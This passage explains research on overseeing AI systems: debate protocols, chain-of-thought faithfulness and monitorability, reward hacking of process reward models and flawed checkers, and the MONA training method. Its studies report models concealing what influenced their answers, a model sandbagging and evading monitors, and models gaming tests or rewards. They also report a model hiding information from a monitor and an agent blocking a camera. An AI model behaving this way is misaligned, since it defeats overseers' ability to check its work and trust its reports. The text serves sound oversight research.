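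Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by using a test that doesn't need the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X* (apart from possibly itself), and concludes that it is prime. At least one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which, because knowing would help them factor the number.

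If the honest debater picks one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split it into claims about smaller ranges in the same way. With 1,000 ranges, at most two contain a factor, so even a judge who could examine a random range completely would find no error at least 99.8% of the time. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, and a judge who can't follow either argument has little basis for choosing between them.

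Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is easy to see through, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that testing for primes is not. They considered the physics arguments more worrying because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the detail filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

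Something similar could happen at the clinic. Suppose the writer divides the patients into 200 groups and says of each group that it will not leave for another clinic. The manager knows from a neighbouring clinic that at least one group always leaves when a clinic closes early, but not which group it will be. Each statement is very likely to be true, so a checker could reasonably accept all 200, even though at least one must be false.

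Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by checking parts of it at random. Random checks can find the flaws in a short argument, or in one that stays correct unless it has many flaws. If a single mistake among 1,000 steps would ruin the conclusion, a supervisor has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 29 random checks are enough. Both figures assume that the supervisor recognises any wrong step they check.

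Earlier theoretical results were more favourable because they assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Limits on computing power also affect honest experts. Long experience gives many experts good reason to be 90% confident in a judgement, but they can't write out a step-by-step argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

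Debate might still work if the honest side didn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have one model, the prover, defend an answer while another, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
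3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses points if it got the direction wrong.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats.
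6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities in the comparison.

Suppose the estimator gives the original claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the smaller claims imply 70%. A prover that output "too high" gains 0.2 points, multiplied by a weight that increases each round.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can report that exactly one part is false and give each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% probability that it is true is only 0.1 too low. If the prover repeats the trick, the error is at most 0.01. The prover gains very little, even though the estimator never finds the false part.

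The paper's theorem has two parts. One protects honest provers, assuming that the prover can answer every question raised by its way of splitting the claim and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on nearly all of them, whatever the estimator does, where *d* is the number of levels into which the prover splits the claim.

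Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, at least a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. In contrast, an argument that needs all of its 30 steps has *ρ* = 30, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 30% chance that the conclusion fails.

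The other part of the theorem limits what dishonest provers can earn, and it doesn't require stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

*P* / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where *P* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and *η* is a small margin. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one, provided the margin is small enough. When an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This is safe, but it would exclude many mathematical proofs, which can fail because of a single step. The researchers suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

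The estimator in the theorem needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as the prover splits each claim into very few parts. The bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The theorem also proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure in the proof can't be run in practice because it needs the true answers at every stage, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator.

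The result also applies to averages over many debates, so it doesn't guarantee that any single recommendation is sound. It assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct, and the researchers list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only to mitigate the problem, and they recommend experiments but report no experimental results. They cite some encouraging tests of debate between language models, but those tests used different rules. For now, the lesson for a supervisor is to prefer conclusions that several independent pieces of evidence support, since these are less likely to depend on one mistake that nobody can find.

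### Reasoning as an argument and as a record

A model's written reasoning can serve as an argument for its answer or as a record of how it reached that answer. Anyone can check an argument. If the clinic's counts are right and the conclusion follows from them, it doesn't matter whether the model reasoned that way. A record must also be faithful, meaning that it includes what influenced the answer. A record would be unfaithful if, for example, the model recommended later hours because the manager mentioned disliking early mornings, but supported the advice only with correct figures about missed appointments.

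An unfaithful argument can still be sound. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may need to give a different argument from the one that convinced them, because the judge doesn't share their intuitions. But faithfulness matters when the manager can't check everything. If a tendency to please influenced the model's advice, the manager has more reason to suspect that it leaves out inconvenient facts.

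In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

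Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. In a second method, Young searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

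| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

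The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position. The table omits it because it rarely changed an answer and added no text that the reasoning could mention. For the other five hints, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

The two methods of judging disagree most when the hint is a professor's opinion. If a model mentions the opinion but claims to have reached the same answer independently, a keyword search would probably still count that as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study, but this isn't evidence of improvement. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may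 also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they are.

A supervisor who reads only the finished report will miss most of these influences. Many of these models write private reasoning before a shorter answer to the user. By a rough keyword count, the private reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they know, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for explanation.

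Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks. It was less common in models trained to reason at length, but still occurred. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies it differently each time. The clinic's manager could ask in separate sessions whether the clinic should close before 10:00 and whether it should stay open before 10:00. If the model gives reasons for "yes" both times, those reasons probably don't explain its answers.

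Incomplete reasoning can still help a supervisor detect serious problems. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that the reasoning only has to be informative about the behaviour the supervisor is looking for. Researchers call this property monitorability.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the overall decrease in monitorability as substantial.

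Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly so they can do more work before writing anything down. Some experts were more concerned about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

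The manager can still check the clinic's argument in the same way, whatever design the model uses. To find out whether the remark about early mornings influenced the advice, the manager can delete the remark and run the request several more times. This test does not rely on the model's account of itself, but it takes extra runs and only works for influences the manager already suspects.

### Premises that neither experiment nor proof can settle

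The clinic could test its forecast by opening at 10:00 for a month and counting missed appointments. But no trial or proof can settle what it owes patients who can only come before work, so people have to judge any premise about that themselves.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines a larger version of this problem, whether people could judge AI-written research on making AI systems safe. Some of that research aims to improve a measurable score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers need judgement to interpret an experiment but can test their interpretation with another. Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research because, like philosophy, it gets little help from experiments or formal methods. An example is an overall AI safety strategy that nobody can test before relying on it.

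Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people can evaluate it, not by how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because scientists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. In philosophy, he finds the clearest progress in results that people can check formally, such as proofs and plainly valid arguments. Readers still have to decide whether to accept the premises.

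Prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this difficulty, because its last round relies on human judgement. A supervisor also can't always prepare the answers in advance. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

He is still cautiously optimistic, mainly because testable research can help with the rest. If AI systems could safely do large amounts of experimental work, people could use them to find out which forms of debate, decomposition and other oversight improve human judgement. They could also study how well a model's good behaviour carries over to harder problems. For example, researchers could train a model on problems of difficulty one, test it on difficulty two, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it at difficulty three, where nobody can check the answers.

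Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI systems to design products or do biology face many of the same evaluation problems. The initial aim is only to match the best human experts, whose work people already have some practice in judging. In 2025 he considered the leading models decent at philosophy and better at it than most smart undergraduates.

He acknowledges that the test with three levels of difficulty fails if a model deliberately misleads its testers. It could also fail without deceit. On easier problems, the arguments that convince graders are usually sound, so a model that has learned to convince graders will do well at the first two levels. At the third level, the graders may no longer be able to tell a sound argument from a convincing one, and the earlier results wouldn't show which of the two the model had learned to produce.

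## Training a model on the checker's verdicts

A supervising layer normally uses step verdicts to decide what to do with one piece of work, but a developer can also use them to train the model that writes the work. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a checker scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A company that sells clinics advice on opening hours could train its model this way to compare rates instead of counts, even though nobody knows the best hours for any of the clinics.

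The risk is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls.

### Why a checker that sorts well can train badly

Suppose a checker gives full marks to any report padded with every field in the clinic's records, relevant or not. If only 1% of existing reports are padded, the weakness hardly affects how well the checker sorts them, and a test on 40 past analyses would probably include none. But padded reports score above average, so training on the checker's verdicts makes the model write more of them. If each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by 1.5, the share of padded reports rises from 1% to about 57% in 12 rounds.

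Retrying without training also gives bad work more chances to pass the checker, but it doesn't change the model. Training on the checker's verdicts can teach the model to produce bad work that passes, and that habit carries over to every later request.

### Process reward models as rewards

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this risk on process reward models for mathematics. They first edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed. The table shows the average changes for two 7-billion-parameter models.

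| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Pairing the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models rightly ignored rewording, but neither penalised all the damaging edits heavily. The paper's text and table give different results for the swapped questions, so it is unclear which model handles them better. According to the text, Skywork most often cut the score by about 0.8 and Qwen left it nearly unchanged. The false assumptions are also an imperfect test. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, which might not affect the rest of the working.

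The researchers then used process reward models to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The paper's summary describes scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two training runs went differently:

- With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the checker, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30.
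- With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen checker, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

The Qwen checker gave each solution the score of its worst step. This is a sensible rule for rejecting unsound work, but it rewards a model for writing almost nothing. For example, a clinic report that only promised to look into missed appointments would score well because it contains no error. A developer can prevent this by also requiring the work to reach its milestones.

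Some of the gain in the Skywork run came from wording. On problems from the following year's competition, training raised the model's average score from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training.

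Rewording had made little difference when tested on ordinary solutions. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that training can expose weaknesses that testing on existing work doesn't.

The model was also very small for such hard problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger model might have improved with the same checkers. The experiment still shows that a rising score alone is not evidence of better reasoning.

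### A task with an exact measure of reasons

In mathematics, researchers can compare a checker's scores with the right answers, but for texts that give reasons, they usually have only another imperfect checker to compare them with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can work out exactly which reasons matter.

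The task is to explain why an access policy, a list of rules in a program, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, which gives 124,416 possible combinations. The program can hold some features fixed, try every value of the others, and check whether the decision changes. This finds every smallest set of features that settles the decision.

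Suppose the clinic's policy blocks an email if it contains patient data and is going to an outside address. The clinic records ten facts about each email, but only those two matter when the policy blocks one. An explanation's true score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of its cited facts that matter and the share of the necessary facts that it cites. (The researchers also subtract penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

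One common substitute for this measure is sufficiency, which is how often the cited facts alone would lead to the same decision.

| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cites the patient data and the outside address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B. Cites only the patient data | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C. Cites all ten facts | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Explanation B scores 0.50 for sufficiency because the policy would have allowed the email to an address inside the clinic. Explanation C gets full marks because its ten facts include the two that settle the decision.

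A checker's selection error is the probability that, given two texts of different true quality, it prefers the worse one, counting ties as half. In this example, the sufficiency checker ranks A and B correctly, ties A with C, and ranks B and C in the wrong order. Its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, no better than chance. On the researchers' own test texts, the sufficiency checker's selection error was about 0.21.

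Selection error depends only on how the checker ranks the texts. A checker that scores every text 0.3 too low has a selection error of zero. That constant error also does no harm in this kind of training, because the program only compares answers to the same request. Developers can calculate selection error before training if they know the true quality of the test texts.

### What the model learned from flawed checkers

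Arunkumar and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B using either the exact measure or one of seven kinds of flawed checker. The exact program scored every explanation in every run, but its scores affected training only in the control runs. After 150 training steps, they tested each model on 96 cases from policies it hadn't trained on. The starting model's true score was 0.731. Where the table gives two results for one checker, they come from two runs.

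| Checker used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Share of necessary facts cited, with no penalty for padding | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| 5% chance of misreading whether the text cites each fact | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| 15% chance of misreading | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
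| 30% chance of misreading | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Groups of similar facts treated as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score on the test cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with facts that didn't matter. The average number of facts it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Late in training, the checker gave full marks to an explanation that cited eight facts, only three of which mattered. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

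The checker that looked only for the correct decision failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly, so the checker usually gave all the explanations for a request the same score. With equal scores, the program could not favor one explanation over another, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Training on several flawed checkers did little or no harm compared with training on the exact measure. The checker with an outdated policy scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and the two models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact measure. The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm, although the researchers had informally expected the model being trained to exploit it.

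This is encouraging for anyone who must use a language model as the checker, but Haiku's task was easy. It only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and the exact program then determined whether those facts mattered. A judge of the clinic's step 3 would have to do both. The result also comes from a single run.

The researchers found that, in these runs, the loss of true quality compared with training on the exact measure was roughly

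loss = *β* × *s* × *u*,

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which the explanations got different scores. The constant *β* was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score work too low on average. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.20. But the researchers fitted the formula to 13 runs that they had already completed, so the close match is not a prediction. Pessimistic checkers weren't safe either, since random misreading at 15% or more left the model worse than when it started.

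The size of the loss did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program with different software and ran the sufficiency checker ten more times, using two models and various settings. The loss was positive in all ten runs and clearly distinguishable from chance in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in the number of parameters trained, numerical precision and length of training did not explain the gap. They could therefore predict which kind of checker would do harm, but not how much. They trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters. Also, real advice rarely has reasons that a program can list completely.

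### Rewarding a step before its results are known

These experiments concern a checker that misjudges a finished text. Training can also go wrong when it rewards a model's early steps for what happens later, because the model might learn to influence the later evaluation instead of doing better work. One of the original arguments for process supervision was that it would remove this incentive.

In *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines a version of the idea that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. The model thinks in isolation, with no time limit, then proposes its next action. Auditors judge a sample of these proposals before seeing any results, and training uses only their judgments. If an action happened to gain the model money, influence or computing power that later helped the project, training would never reward the model for that gain.

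Byrnes accepts that this works for that particular problem, but the model still learns to make its proposals look good. He expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than rewarding a model for gaining power. He is more worried that a capable model could develop long-term goals of its own anyway, because predicting what auditors will approve involves thinking about the future they care about.

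Byrnes also expects this training to make the model much less capable. Suppose a model designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Since the model's only reason to choose the question is the audit's verdict, the audit has to distinguish it from perhaps a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is reasonable. The problem is worst for steps that gather information, because their value is hard to explain in advance. Byrnes doubts that such a system could achieve anything significant, though he warns that his view depends on his assumptions about how future AI will work and that there may be good counterarguments.

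Byrnes later added that the idea is now also known as MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned it into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise

*r<sub>i</sub>* + *γr*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …,

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward at that step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

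*r<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>i</sub>*,

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the supervisor's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The supervisor must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the clinic's writer must define "early" and then make a recommendation, and the checker gives higher scores to recommendations backed by a large difference in rates. Ordinary training could teach the writer to choose whichever definition makes the difference look largest. Under MONA, the reward for the definition depends only on whether the supervisor thinks it is sensible when the writer proposes it.

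Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar situation in programming. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered very little, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, followed by poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps. In another experiment, a model learned under ordinary training to pass forbidden information to its own later step while hiding it from a monitor. It did not learn to do this with MONA.

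The researchers also used a small grid world, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. An agent trained to consider enough future steps learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended.

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When the researchers had another, unchanging model finish the task and based approval on the outcome, the hacking returned. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The researchers therefore recommend making each step no larger than the supervisor can judge accurately. Like Byrnes, they accept that such a model is unlikely to discover a brilliant strategy that no human would approve in advance. In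 early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

A supervisor can't judge every step of a long training run, so a developer would probably need a model to predict the supervisor's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this on a small scale. In the original researchers' published data, an agent with ordinary training hacked the camera in 91.5% of games, while an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. With approval from a trained classifier, Heath's best agent also never hacked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

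Heath attributes this to training for too few steps, at most 3,072 compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes its task has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

For work like the clinic's, MONA's disadvantage may be smaller than Byrnes fears. He compares it with training on results, and this kind of advice seldom produces clear ones. The supervisor still has to recognise useful questions. If the writer proposed asking whether there is a queue at the desk before 10:00, a supervisor who thought the records were accurate might see no point in it.

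### Keeping private reasoning out of the reward

Step checkers can also read a model's private reasoning, so a developer might be tempted to base part of the reward on it. If a checker penalises a model whenever its private reasoning mentions that the manager dislikes early mornings, the model could learn to ignore that preference or to follow it without mentioning it. Both would get the same reward, but the second would leave the supervisor without a warning sign.

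*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. It adds that people who rate a model's answers may indirectly shape its reasoning if they can see it, and that using the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training tasks could, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Training on final results alone may not keep the reasoning readable either, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow it.

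Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training removes only the behaviour that the monitor can detect.

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's private reasoning during training, but it has done so by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains that the language models that assigned rewards could read the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

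Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function had access to about 8% of the reasoning during Claude Mythos's training, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading a model's reasoning for its safety claims, but warns that later models could inherit misleading habits if developers use such reasoning to start training them.

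The evidence doesn't yet show how much training pressure it takes to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully, but the paper predates GPT-6 Astra, which showed a drop. Until researchers understand the causes better, the cautious choice is to reward only the steps in the submitted report and use the private reasoning only for monitoring.

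### A procedure for training on step verdicts

A developer who wants to train a model on a checker's verdicts can reduce the risk of reward hacking as follows:

1. **Audit the checker.** Have an expert rank pairs of reports without seeing the checker's scores, then calculate the selection error. Include padded reports, reports that say almost nothing and reports that omit a necessary count, and calculate the error for each type separately. Note whether the checker's mistakes are mostly too generous, and fix any type of bad report that it prefers to a good one.
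2. **Run a short trial.** Count how often all the answers to a request get the same score. If this happens most of the time, the model will learn very little and the checker needs finer distinctions.
3. **Keep a separate measure out of training.** For the clinic reports, an expert could grade a random sample from each stage of training. These grades must never affect the reward. The developer also shouldn't try many versions of the training and keep the one with the best grades, because the grades would then gradually become a target too.
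4. **Watch both measures.** At regular intervals, compare the checker's average score with the expert's. Track simple features as well, such as how many facts each report cites and how many reports make no recommendation.
5. **Stop when the gap grows.** If the checker's score rises while the expert's stays level or falls, go back to the last version from before they separated. Find out what the checker has been overrating, correct it and repeat the audit before continuing.

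The developer should look for a checker's score that is rising faster than the separate measure, because a large gap between the two is not a problem in itself. The checker with the outdated policy scored its models more than 0.3 too low at the end of training, yet those models were among the best. A constant gap doesn't prove safety, however. In one of the replication runs, the checker that looked only for the correct decision gave almost full marks throughout, while true quality ended 0.094 lower than with the exact measure.

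Small samples can also make the gap seem to grow when it hasn't. If the expert passes 70% of 50 reports at one stage and 60% of 50 different reports at the next, the difference could easily be chance, though it probably wouldn't be with 400 reports at each stage. Using the same requests at every stage gives a more precise comparison for the same expert time, as long as the model never trains on those requests.
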